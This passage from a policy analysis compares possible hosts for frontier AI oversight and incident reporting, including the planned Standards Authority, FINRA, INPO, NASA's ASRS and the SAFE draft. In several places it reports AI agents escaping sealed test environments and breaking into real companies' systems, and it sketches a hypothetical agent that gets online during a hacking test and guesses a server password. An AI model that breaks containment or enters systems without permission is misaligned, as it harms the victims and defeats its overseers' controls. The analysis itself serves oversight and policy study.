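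On 24 September the plan got a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies had first asked for a supervised body, so the unsupervised one was their second choice.

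#### The candidates

The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump White House, about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat. They also approached Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden. 李 also lists Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg among the people discussed for the top posts, but says the working group had not formally contacted everyone on its list. Most of these people are better known for politics than for testing AI models. Having a former official from each party might help the Authority survive a change of government.

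Two people with technical backgrounds, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, were under consideration as scientific advisers. Barnes founded METR, one of the two groups that reviewed OpenAI's logs after the Hugging Face breach. Christiano advises the US government's testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject far better than most possible candidates. But METR is an obvious applicant for any certificate the Authority might give to auditors, and the OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit parent of OpenAI, which the Authority would judge. There are few experts on frontier models without such ties, so any host, including a government, will face this problem.

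#### What the Authority would do

According to 李, the working group envisions an Authority that would support outside testing of models before release, write the rules by which developers report safety and security incidents, certify auditors, and spell out what the companies must do to keep the safety promises they have already made. The last task could be valuable. If a developer has promised to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, someone has to say in advance which test result counts as too dangerous, and at present that is usually the developer.

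The incident rules would probably be the first test of the Authority's independence, because the founders would help decide whether their own past accidents would have been reportable. A rule that covered only accidents that injured people, for example, would exclude most of the 2026 break-ins, including several by the founders' own models.

The group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. Some in the group wanted it to supplement the government's testing centre, which they thought had too few resources. The group had also not decided who the Authority's members would be. The planners expected the first round of evaluations to exclude Meta and many developers of open models, though a developer could come under the rules later if its models became capable enough. The Authority would set that threshold.

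### Where the plan stood in December 2026

In early December 2026 the Standards Authority was still a plan. At least one news aggregator reported that it formally launched in October, but more reliable sources do not confirm this, and the founders were aiming to launch at the end of the year at the earliest.

The same three companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, together with Meta, NVIDIA and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members who receive the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set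 standards. The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the companies understood "that they have to self-police", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The accord overlaps with the Authority's intended work and may make the Authority less urgent. It has also attracted the two companies whose heads resisted a common regulator. The text makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to what Zuckerberg wanted. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* judged that the commitments went little further than frontier developers had already promised. It said the regular meetings could matter most, because they might let the companies discuss safety without breaking antitrust law.

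On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six signatories and agreed on dates. The companies are to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board review by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

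The Authority was supposed to certify auditors, but given these dates, each company will probably have chosen its auditor before the Authority exists. If it opens in 2027, one of its first decisions will be whether to approve the firms its own founders have already hired.

### FINRA and the Authority compared

The founders chose FINRA as their model, but FINRA works because of a legal structure that the Authority would not have. Congress requires FINRA membership of nearly every firm that trades securities for the public, and a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA.

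When FINRA wants a new rule, it normally files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative, and it inspects FINRA much as FINRA inspects brokers. If FINRA fines or suspends a firm, the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably may not expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

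| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | The SEC | None (The Information) |
| Who must belong | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | Undecided; Meta and many open-model developers outside the first evaluations (李) |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, in most cases | No outside approval reported |
| Inspection | FINRA's own examiners visit members | Undecided whether the Authority tests models itself (李) |
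| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | Not set out (Stan) |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the federal courts | None reported |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Undecided |
| Public record | Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary history | None reported |

Compulsory membership and supervision depend on each other. A broker that dislikes a FINRA ruling can't resign without giving up its business with the public. This makes FINRA powerful enough to hurt a firm unfairly, so someone has to supervise it. An AI developer could leave the Authority at any time and keep selling its models. The Authority would therefore need less supervision to protect its members, but much more to protect the public from members agreeing to go easy on each other.

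The number of members matters too. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can expel one with little effect on its income. If the Authority suspended one of its three founders, it would lose a third of its founding members and perhaps a similar share of its budget, and its staff would know this before they opened the investigation.

Public supervision can also fail. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm and missed one of the largest frauds in history. But Congress could then question the SEC about its failure, and the SEC could demand changes at FINRA. If the Authority missed something comparable, it would answer only to the companies it oversees.

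### Objections to the plan and the developers' replies

#### A cartel of the largest developers

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) he questions who writes them, who may take part and whose interests they protect.

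The harm could occur without bad intentions. If the Authority required six weeks of testing by a certified auditor before every release, Google could absorb the cost and the delay, but a developer with a few hundred business customers might not. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made the same argument against the legal safety requirements that Amodei proposed on 30 November. He called them "regulatory capture" because large labs can afford fixed costs that small ones can't, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article.

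Under the reported plan, the Authority would examine only models above its capability threshold, so small developers would at first avoid the cost. This answers only part of Gomez's complaint, because by the time a Cohere model crossed the threshold, three competitors would have written the tests, chosen the auditors and got used to both. Gomez also has a commercial interest here, but that doesn't make him wrong about the order of events.

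#### Opposition from Meta and NVIDIA

*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Meta's position is that no common body, public or private, should govern AI safety, and that every company should answer for its own products. This would prevent a cartel, but the failures of 2026 are evidence against it. Several developers, including Meta, had agents reach beyond their test environments, and each had to discover separately that its supposedly sealed tests could leak. A shared standard for isolating tests might have prevented some of these failures.

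Huang called the recent warnings about AI irresponsible, and the idea that AI could destroy humanity "not grounded on science". If he is right, a body designed around catastrophic risk would waste effort. But the Authority would also deal with ordinary accidents, and NVIDIA has already built two coalitions around those.

#### Critics who want binding rules

Other critics think the plan asks too little of the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders called for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", CNA reported. Bill Gates also said self-regulation was not enough. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems with strong hacking skills. The body would keep a registry of serious security incidents, which the scientists eventually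 want made public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised another objection, telling The Information, according to 李, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation, whether or not it solves anything. The Forum's own history gives the remark some weight, since three of its members now want a second body in which they would again make safety commitments to each other.

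#### Expertise and government inaction

The developers and their supporters reply that only the frontier companies have the people and computers to test frontier models properly. Industry insiders say the government's testing centre lacks expertise and money, according to ETV Bharat. They may well be right about the money. The argument supports industry funding and borrowed engineers, but it doesn't follow that the companies should also control the rules. Hassabis himself combined industry money with government backing in his July proposal.

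Their second reply is that the government has already had an opportunity to act. The draft order stalled, and the White House told the companies to agree among themselves. If the alternative is a public body at some unknown date, an imperfect private body in 2027 could at least write a common testing standard that lawmakers could later adopt. This is the better of the two arguments, but it depends on the private body not becoming an excuse to postpone legislation.

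The founders don't claim that voluntary rules are enough. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, and wrote that only a law could ensure that every company complied. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. A company risks very little by asking for a law it doesn't expect to get, but Anthropic also delayed preparatory training of its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan. The delay costs money, which makes the appeals harder to dismiss as public relations.

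### Responsible Care: self-regulation without penalties

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after disasters, and one of these attempts has been evaluated unusually carefully. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the American chemical industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme its members had to adopt. They promised to follow a set of principles and six codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and running plants safely, but nobody from outside checked whether they did.

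Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared chemical companies that belonged to the association with those that did not. They used the federal government's register of toxic emissions to follow more than 3,000 American plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry, because a large dye works will always emit more than a small perfume factory, however well it is managed.

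Companies in the programme were on average larger and better known than non-members, and polluted more for their type of business. After the programme began, members did not clean up faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found signs that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox suggest that without penalties, such a programme attracts companies that need a better reputation and gives them one whether or not they change anything.

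The comparison is imperfect because companies chose whether to join the association, and members may have differed from non-members in ways that statistics can't fully correct. The study also measured pollution, while accidents are closer to what worries people about AI. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that plants in Responsible Care had fewer accidents than comparable plants outside it. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and hurts its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

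If that explanation is right, AI developers would regulate themselves best where they have the most to lose, such as in protecting their models from theft, and worse where the harm falls on others. The Hugging Face breach is closer to the second case, although it did lead to a lawsuit against OpenAI.

King and Lenox could do their study only because federal law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. Nobody could do a similar study of the Frontier Model Forum today, because there is no comparable public register of AI failures and the Forum already includes most of the leading American developers, which leaves few companies to compare them with.

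### INPO: peer review with a regulator behind it

The American nuclear industry had more success. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a nuclear plant joined. About every two years a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies inspects each plant for roughly two weeks and grades it. INPO does not publish the grades, but company heads learn how their plants compare with the others.

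The nuclear industry hosts INPO, and INPO's reports are as confidential as the Forum's. But unlike the Forum, INPO is backed by financial and regulatory pressure. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, also inspects plants itself and can shut them down.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) shows how much INPO depended on the regulator to get companies to act on its peer reviews. INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and they had largely ignored it. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a harshly critical assessment, other power companies added their own pressure, and the top executives left.

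Safety at American reactors improved greatly after 1979. Emergency shutdowns, for example, fell from several a year at a typical reactor to fewer than one. INPO's contribution is hard to determine because the Commission tightened its own rules in the same years and no company stayed outside INPO for comparison. Both INPO's reviewers and the Commission's inspectors missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

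Rees took his title from the idea that an accident at one nuclear plant could ruin the whole industry, so every company had a reason to care about the worst operator. AI developers are in a similar position because one serious accident could bring strict laws for all of them. But when INPO began, most power companies were regional monopolies. An engineer from Ohio could inspect a control room in Georgia without learning anything that would win customers away from its owner. If Google's engineers inspected OpenAI's training records, they would be reading a competitor's plans. The Authority would therefore need inspectors who don't work for a rival, which makes its power to certify auditors more important than the rest of its programme. As of early December 2026, it also had no regulator behind it with the power to stop a member that ignored those auditors.

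## Who receives and holds incident reports

An AI developer that reports an accident takes a commercial risk that the power companies in INPO largely avoided. Its report may contain the instructions it gave the model, a log of what the model did and the name of any company the model broke into. Whoever receives the report could use this information against the developer, so the choice of host affects whether the developer reports the accident.

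### One report from intake to publication

Suppose a developer, Alder, is testing how well an AI agent can hack. The test is meant to be cut off from the internet, but the agent gets online, guesses the password of a payroll company's server, looks at a few folder names and stops. The payroll company notices nothing. Alder's engineers find the episode in their logs a week later and send a report to a shared incident centre.

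At intake, the centre learns Alder's name, the date, and that Alder has a model good enough to break into a server, perhaps an unannounced one. An employee could leak this to a journalist. If the centre's host sells a competing model, its sales staff could also misuse the information by advising customers to ask Alder about its test environments, and nobody would ever trace that advice back to the report.

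Many reports never reach the people meant to receive them. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, even experienced researchers often don't know where to report a flaw in a model, because developers keep separate inboxes for different kinds of report. Many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. The channels are also unconnected, so a report sent to one developer doesn't reach the others.

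Next, an analyst checks the report by calling Alder's engineers. Their answers may reveal more than the report did, since the analyst has to ask which safeguards were off and why nobody read the logs for a week. The centre may also have a separate report from the payroll company, and it needs names and times to tell that both describe the same event. It therefore can't delete those details on arrival, and while it keeps them, a hacker could steal them or a court could demand them.

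The centre then de-identifies the report by removing anything that would reveal who sent it or whom it concerns. This is difficult in AI because so few companies could have had the accident. If the edited report describes a frontier developer's agent escaping from a hacking test, a well-informed reader can narrow the developer down to five or six companies, and one detail about the software may identify which one. The centre could delete that detail too, but other developers may need it to fix the same vulnerability.

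A host that analyses incident reports can see things that no single reporter can. Irregular, the contractor behind the tests in which Anthropic's and Google's models broke out, worked for several developers, and a host holding reports from two of them could have noticed the common supplier. A host could also misuse this overview to rank developers by the number of incidents they reported, which would punish the ones that search their logs most carefully.

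The payroll company needs a quick warning that specifies which server and which password are involved. Those details may allow it to identify Alder, and it has lawyers and no obligation to the centre. A host that wanted to protect Alder could delay the warning by asking for one more round of confirmation.

The host decides how to word the published lesson and when to release it. A host hostile to Alder could release it in the week Alder launches a product, while one friendly to Alder could put it in an appendix, where fewer people would read it.

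### When a company will report

If no law requires Alder to report, it will compare what it gains with what it risks. Let V be the benefit it can get only by reporting and q the chance that the host delivers it. Let C be the cost of a leak and p the chance of one. Alder reports if

q × V > p × C

V includes only the benefits Alder gets by contributing, such as the centre's analysis of Alder's own logs or a match with another company's case. It excludes general warnings that go to every member, because Alder will receive those whether or not it contributes. A centre that shares everything equally may therefore do a lot of good but give each member little reason to contribute.

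Suppose the benefit is worth $2 million to Alder and a leak would cost it $20 million in lawsuits, lost customers and lost secrets. These figures are invented.

| Host | q | Expected benefit, q × V | p | Expected cost, p × C | Does Alder report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer with good analysts | 0.5 | $1.0m | 0.10 | $2.0m | No |
| Neutral host with good analysts | 0.5 | $1.0m | 0.03 | $0.6m | Yes |
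| Neutral host with poor analysts | 0.2 | $0.4m | 0.03 | $0.6m | No |

Alder will report an incident to a host with good analysts if it thinks the chance of a leak is below 5 per cent. If the analysts are poor, the chance must be below 2 per cent, which even a neutral host may not achieve. A forum that replaces a developer's engineers with impartial administrators can therefore lose reports that it hoped to attract.

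Alder's decision to report depends on its own estimate of p, so a rival host might have excellent security and still receive no reports. Scale AI similarly lost customers even though nobody had shown that it leaked their data.

Changing C or V can also change the result, even if the host stays the same. If lawsuits and fines make up $12 million of the $20 million and a law removes them, C falls to $8 million, the expected cost of using the rival host falls to $0.8 million, and Alder reports even to a competitor. Raising V also works if the host can offer reporters something they can't get elsewhere. American aviation has combined all of these measures for fifty years.

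### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same part of the approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

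#### Why NASA became the host

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can suspend them, opened a reporting programme in May 1975. It promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them, and it waived punishment for most unintentional violations. Reynard, then director of the system that replaced this programme, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that pilots and others in aviation still had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules.

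The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA did aviation research as well as spaceflight and had no power to discipline pilots. By August 1975 the two agencies had drafted an agreement that made NASA the broker and had the FAA pay, according to Flying, an aviation magazine. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

NASA had no stake in punishing pilots, but it wanted the reports because its researchers studied human error and had few other first-hand accounts. This probably made it a better host than an agency with no interest in the subject. It also hired a contractor, Battelle, whose analysts came to do most of the processing, so pilots had to trust a private organisation as well as NASA.

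This case isolates the effect of the host unusually well, because the FAA offered a waiver and a promise of protection first under its own programme and then under NASA's. The main changes in April 1976 were who held the reports and who removed the names.

#### How NASA removes the names

The paper form has a strip along the top for the reporter's name and contact details. When Reynard described the process in the mid-1990s, a lawyer with a background in aviation read the reports as they came in. Reports of crimes went to the Justice Department and reports of accidents went to the federal accident investigators, with the reporters' names attached. NASA told those reporters that they had lost their protection.

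The remaining reports go to analysts who have worked as pilots, controllers or mechanics. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to the end of 2023, describes the current procedure. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event into one record, and an analyst may call the reporter to clarify a point while the name is still available.

The analyst then detaches the strip and posts it back to the reporter with a date stamp. The analyst also replaces the names of people and companies and the aircraft's number with neutral substitutes. After a final check, NASA destroys the original, including the electronic copy, so no court can obtain it from NASA and no future NASA administrator can decide to release it. *Flight recorders without immunity*, a short commentary by TinyFish, says that no identities have been breached, and NASA has long claimed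 the same.

#### What reporters get in return

Reporters have two kinds of legal protection. One is use immunity, which means the FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish anybody. The FAA put this into a regulation in 1979, with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

The other protection is the waiver of punishment. The FAA may learn of a violation from radar or a witness and record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The pilot uses the stamped strip to prove that they reported the event.

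The FAA tightened the original waiver in July 1979 after a dispute about whether it should exist. Reynard thought this probably saved the programme, because a regulator could not have tolerated the broader version for long. Reynard also thought a reporting system could perhaps do without the waiver, but not without use immunity.

NASA's role lowers p, and use immunity lowers C. The waiver raises V only for people who report, so a pilot who has drifted off an assigned altitude has a strong selfish reason to fill in the form that evening. But pilots most readily report the mistakes for which they fear a penalty, so ASRS's numbers are a poor guide to how often each kind of mistake happens.

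#### How many reports came in

ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, 1,407 of them relevant to safety, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a NASA summary of those months. It sent 130 alerts and got replies to 108. NASA puts the early average at about 400 reports a month. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives a lower early figure, about 3,000 a year, and a later one of 32,000 a year. By 2023 the average was 8,841 a month. NASA's anniversary issue gives more than 10,000 a month as typical, but its table shows 8,846 for February 2026.

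Most of this growth is little evidence about neutrality, because NASA was the host throughout. Reporting online is easier than posting a form, and some reports now arrive automatically from airlines' own programmes. Comparing the FAA's eleven months with NASA's first year would be more useful, but NASA's anniversary history gives no count for the FAA's programme. The FAA's decision to hand over the programme is better evidence. It had the staff, money and legal authority to keep the programme, but handed it to NASA within a year because its own involvement was discouraging people from reporting.

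ASRS cannot order fixes, so it passes warnings to whoever can. In 2023, for example, it told the FAA that pilots' and controllers' charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern at a navigation beacon, and the FAA arranged to correct them. Nobody had crashed, and a busy regulator could have dismissed the report as trivial. Reynard wrote that the staff had given up trying to define a trivial report, because several dull reports together sometimes pointed to a serious problem.

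That experience counts against the Frontier Model Forum's worry that minor reports would hide the serious ones. But ASRS can accept every report because its expert analysts screen them all, and only some go on to full analysis and the public database.

Anonymity is the hardest part of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to copy. A report from "an airline captain" could have come from any of tens of thousands of people, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. ASRS also takes reports from individuals, who often want protection from their employers as much as from the government. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an engineer at a developer, but most AI proposals expect the company to submit the report after legal review.

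### The SAFE draft

ASRS is the declared model for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance published as a draft on 4 August 2026. Developers, cloud providers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that use AI agents would take part.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives the best press account of the duties. Members would have to report an AI system that entered or exploited someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. Members would have to preserve the evidence, including the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, and the permissions and passwords it had.

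The draft clearly reflects the summer's break-ins, in several of which the developer or the model mistook a real company for part of a simulation. Under the draft, this mistake can explain a break-in, "but it does not remove the duty to report it". SAFE would also cover many break-ins that fall outside California's narrower definition.

| Deadline in the draft | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organisations affected |
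| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

Some of these periods are similar to deadlines companies already face under other laws. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach, and listed companies in the United States have four business days to disclose a cyberattack once they judge it material.

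The 30-day deadline leaves companies room to delay. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft makes it "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company that wants to wait will usually have one of these constraints. OpenAI's quick announcement in July would have met every early deadline. The 30-day rule would have mattered for Google's delay over Gemini's break-ins, unless Google had invoked one of the constraints.

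#### Who would hold the reports

According to the Linux Foundation, the draft's independence clause is meant to keep any single vendor or "industry segment" from controlling SAFE's findings. Including segments is useful because it would stop, say, the makers of open models from jointly running an exchange that judges closed ones.

But the clause is about findings, and a reporter has at least as much to fear from people who read the raw evidence. An engineer seconded from a rival could study Alder's prompts for a month without influencing the conclusions. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that the alliance, which includes many competing companies, would itself analyse what it received. TinyFish is a thin source, but it lists an independent holder of the data among the things SAFE lacks, and that gap is serious. The FAA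 and NASA decided who would hold pilots' reports before any were submitted.

The draft would admit government agencies as "non-controlling observers". They couldn't steer the exchange, which may reassure companies that dislike regulation. But pilots avoided the FAA because they worried about what the regulator would learn, and observer status doesn't solve that problem. The arrangement would be harmless if observers saw only de-identified lessons. If they sat in while analysts discussed a named company's logs, that company would in effect be reporting to the government, without the immunity that pilots have.

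#### What protection reporters would have

Axios noted that SAFE would offer no legal safe harbour. TinyFish quotes a line from the draft under which regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights", and concludes that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand records that a member had preserved for everyone's benefit. A private exchange has no power to bind a court, so it could hardly have promised protection from such demands.

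The alliance hopes that companies' habit of sharing cybersecurity information will be enough to get them to report AI incidents. Julien Soriano, an NVIDIA security executive, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. However, the developers with the most to disclose had not joined the alliance, and a company's willingness to share before it has had an accident is weak evidence that it would share after one.

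The comparison with aviation is also muddled. NVIDIA's Justin Boitano likened the software around an agent, which can record everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The Linux Foundation described ASRS as a system for analysing flight accidents. But ASRS works from what reporters write and say, and it passes accidents to investigators with legal powers. The core of SAFE's list is real break-ins with victims, which resemble the events that NASA refuses to keep confidential.

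Near misses are much closer to what ASRS collects, and they may be the more valuable half of the proposal. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when an agent tests a boundary and fails, the attempt never makes the news, although companies running similar agents need to know about it. The usual channels for software flaws don't help, because often there is no faulty code to repair.

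Admitting a near miss also costs less, because there is no victim to sue. If a leak would cost Alder $5 million instead of $20 million, the expected cost of telling even a rival host falls to $0.5 million, and Alder reports. An exchange that began with near misses could build a record of keeping secrets before asking for reports of the worst incidents.

The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments on 2 September, the day the Linux Foundation took over. Techzine described SAFE that month as something the alliance was expected to produce. There has been no public sign since of a final text or a first report.

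### The AI Incident Database

A host can avoid leaks by holding only public information. The AI Incident Database collects cases that are already public, mostly from the press, and anyone can submit one. Sean McGregor began it in late 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together. A separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database. *The Guardian* has relied on the database's analysis of deepfake fraud, and the OECD built on its work when designing a common format for incident reports.

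McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would add their own records, but after eight years this has hardly happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames liability. A plaintiff suing for damages has to show harm, and a company that records the harms its product has caused, and why, creates evidence for the plaintiff. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and some two thousand similar suits were waiting on the result. McGregor expects courts to treat AI products the same way.

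Companies do keep records that serve some of the same purposes, such as user complaints and bug reports, but they avoid calling them incidents.

McGregor has spent years asking companies to contribute, and this explanation fits the calculation, but it is only one person's, and companies also have trade secrets and reputations to protect. The database has a neutral host with no model to sell, but neutrality helps little when a host can't keep reports confidential, and this one publishes what it receives. For a company contributing a failure that isn't yet known, p is therefore close to 1, and no plausible benefit can outweigh that.

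McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without creating new liabilities. This is realistic and would make each company's products safer, but one company could remain unaware of hazards another had already found. Aviation was in roughly this position in October 1974, when United's pilots knew about a mountain hazard that TWA's pilots did not.

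McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents. Public agencies have collected reports of software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies accept this because it helps them defend themselves. Collecting data on harms to consumers meets far more resistance. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, would define the competing terms and open a path to federal reporting, which would be voluntary at first. Starting with security would delay reporting of other harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to commit suicide, which is not a security incident by any ordinary definition.

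### Developers as hosts of their own reports

Developers also disclose incidents under their own schemes, including one that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. A company that publishes its own incidents needs no intermediary. It already has the logs, can publish within a day, and has no outside analyst who could leak anything.

The company also decides whether to disclose an event, which facts to include and when to stop investigating. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach was prompt and detailed, but METR and Redwood had to correct its explanation of why the agents had attacked. Even when companies report honestly under such a scheme, readers may be unable to distinguish a developer that has few accidents from one that reports few. The scheme also doesn't connect one developer's cases with another's, which only a host holding reports from both could do.

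Flaws that outsiders find raise the same difficulty. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a standard report form, rewards for people who find flaws, and legal wording that developers could adopt to protect researchers acting in good faith. It also recommended a central organisation to sort the reports and pass them to everyone concerned. Someone who found a jailbreak that works on four companies' models would then need to file only one report.

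### Reports to state authorities

When a law requires the report, the developer's calculation changes, because silence has a price as well. If F is the fine for not reporting and d the chance that the state finds out, the developer reports when

q × V + d × F > p × C

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. If the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, the threat of the maximum penalty adds $0.3 million to the left side. The company would then report to the neutral but inexpert host, since $0.7 million exceeds $0.6 million. But the extra $0.3 million is far too little to offset the risk of reporting to a host that the company thinks has a 10 per cent chance of leaking. Most large companies would obey the law without doing this calculation, but based on it, they will probably be tempted to read the definition of an incident narrowly.

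The host in California is the Office of Emergency Services, which deals mainly with fires, floods and earthquakes. Like NASA, it can't fine those who report to it, which in California is a matter for the attorney general. SB 53 also exempts the reports from the state's public records law. But the office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. NASA promised to keep a pilot's name from the FAA, but the California office makes no similar promise about the officials who enforce the law, which developers will have noticed after the attorney general sued OpenAI in November.

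From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. Because so few companies are covered and the reporting threshold is so high, there may be few incidents to combine. If the office received two reports in a year, it could publish almost nothing about either without identifying the developer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. New York's new office for frontier AI is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and is used to handling confidential information from companies it can punish. An early report helps the state respond, but after three days a developer may not know what happened. In July, OpenAI's agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for more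 than three days before OpenAI realised the agents were its own.

McGregor points out that the infrastructure for analysing and distributing mandatory reports at scale doesn't exist yet. A state office can satisfy the law by receiving a report and filing it. Developers in other states depend on analysts to learn from that report, and the statutes don't provide any. Singapore's proposed pilot, which would collect reports across borders, faces the same shortage of analysts.

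### An analysis centre for AI

Some American industries already have a central body that receives incident reports, called an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. The US government began encouraging them in 1998, and banks set up theirs the following year. A bank that sees a new kind of attack tells the centre, whose analysts remove the bank's name if it wishes and warn the other members, often within hours. The members fund the centre, which has no power to punish them.

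The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. It is still a proposal. The central organisation that Stanford CRFM recommended would be similar, but it would handle flaws in models and serve researchers and the public as well as companies.

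An AI-ISAC would have trained analysts and a tested procedure, so q could be high from the start. Creating one would also fit McGregor's advice to begin with security. If one had existed on 16 July, Hugging Face could have used it.

It is less clear that OpenAI could have used such a centre. A bank that reports an attack is the victim, and the other banks sympathise because they may be next. But a developer whose agent has broken into another company would be reporting itself as the attacker, possibly to a centre where the victim is also a member. The existing centres' good record of sharing comes almost entirely from victims, so it doesn't show that a centre would receive the reports that mattered most in 2026. To get those, an AI-ISAC would need something like the stamped strip that can spare pilots a penalty when they report an incident. The department that leads the centre cannot by itself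 waive penalties sought by state attorneys general or stop a victim from suing.

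## Who controls access, tests and publication in shared evaluations

An incident exchange has only the information that developers give it. An evaluator can gather its own by running the model, reading the developer's records and questioning its engineers. However, the developer owns the model and the records, employs the engineers and often drafts the contract, so it can shape the result without changing any scores.

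### Four decisions behind a test result

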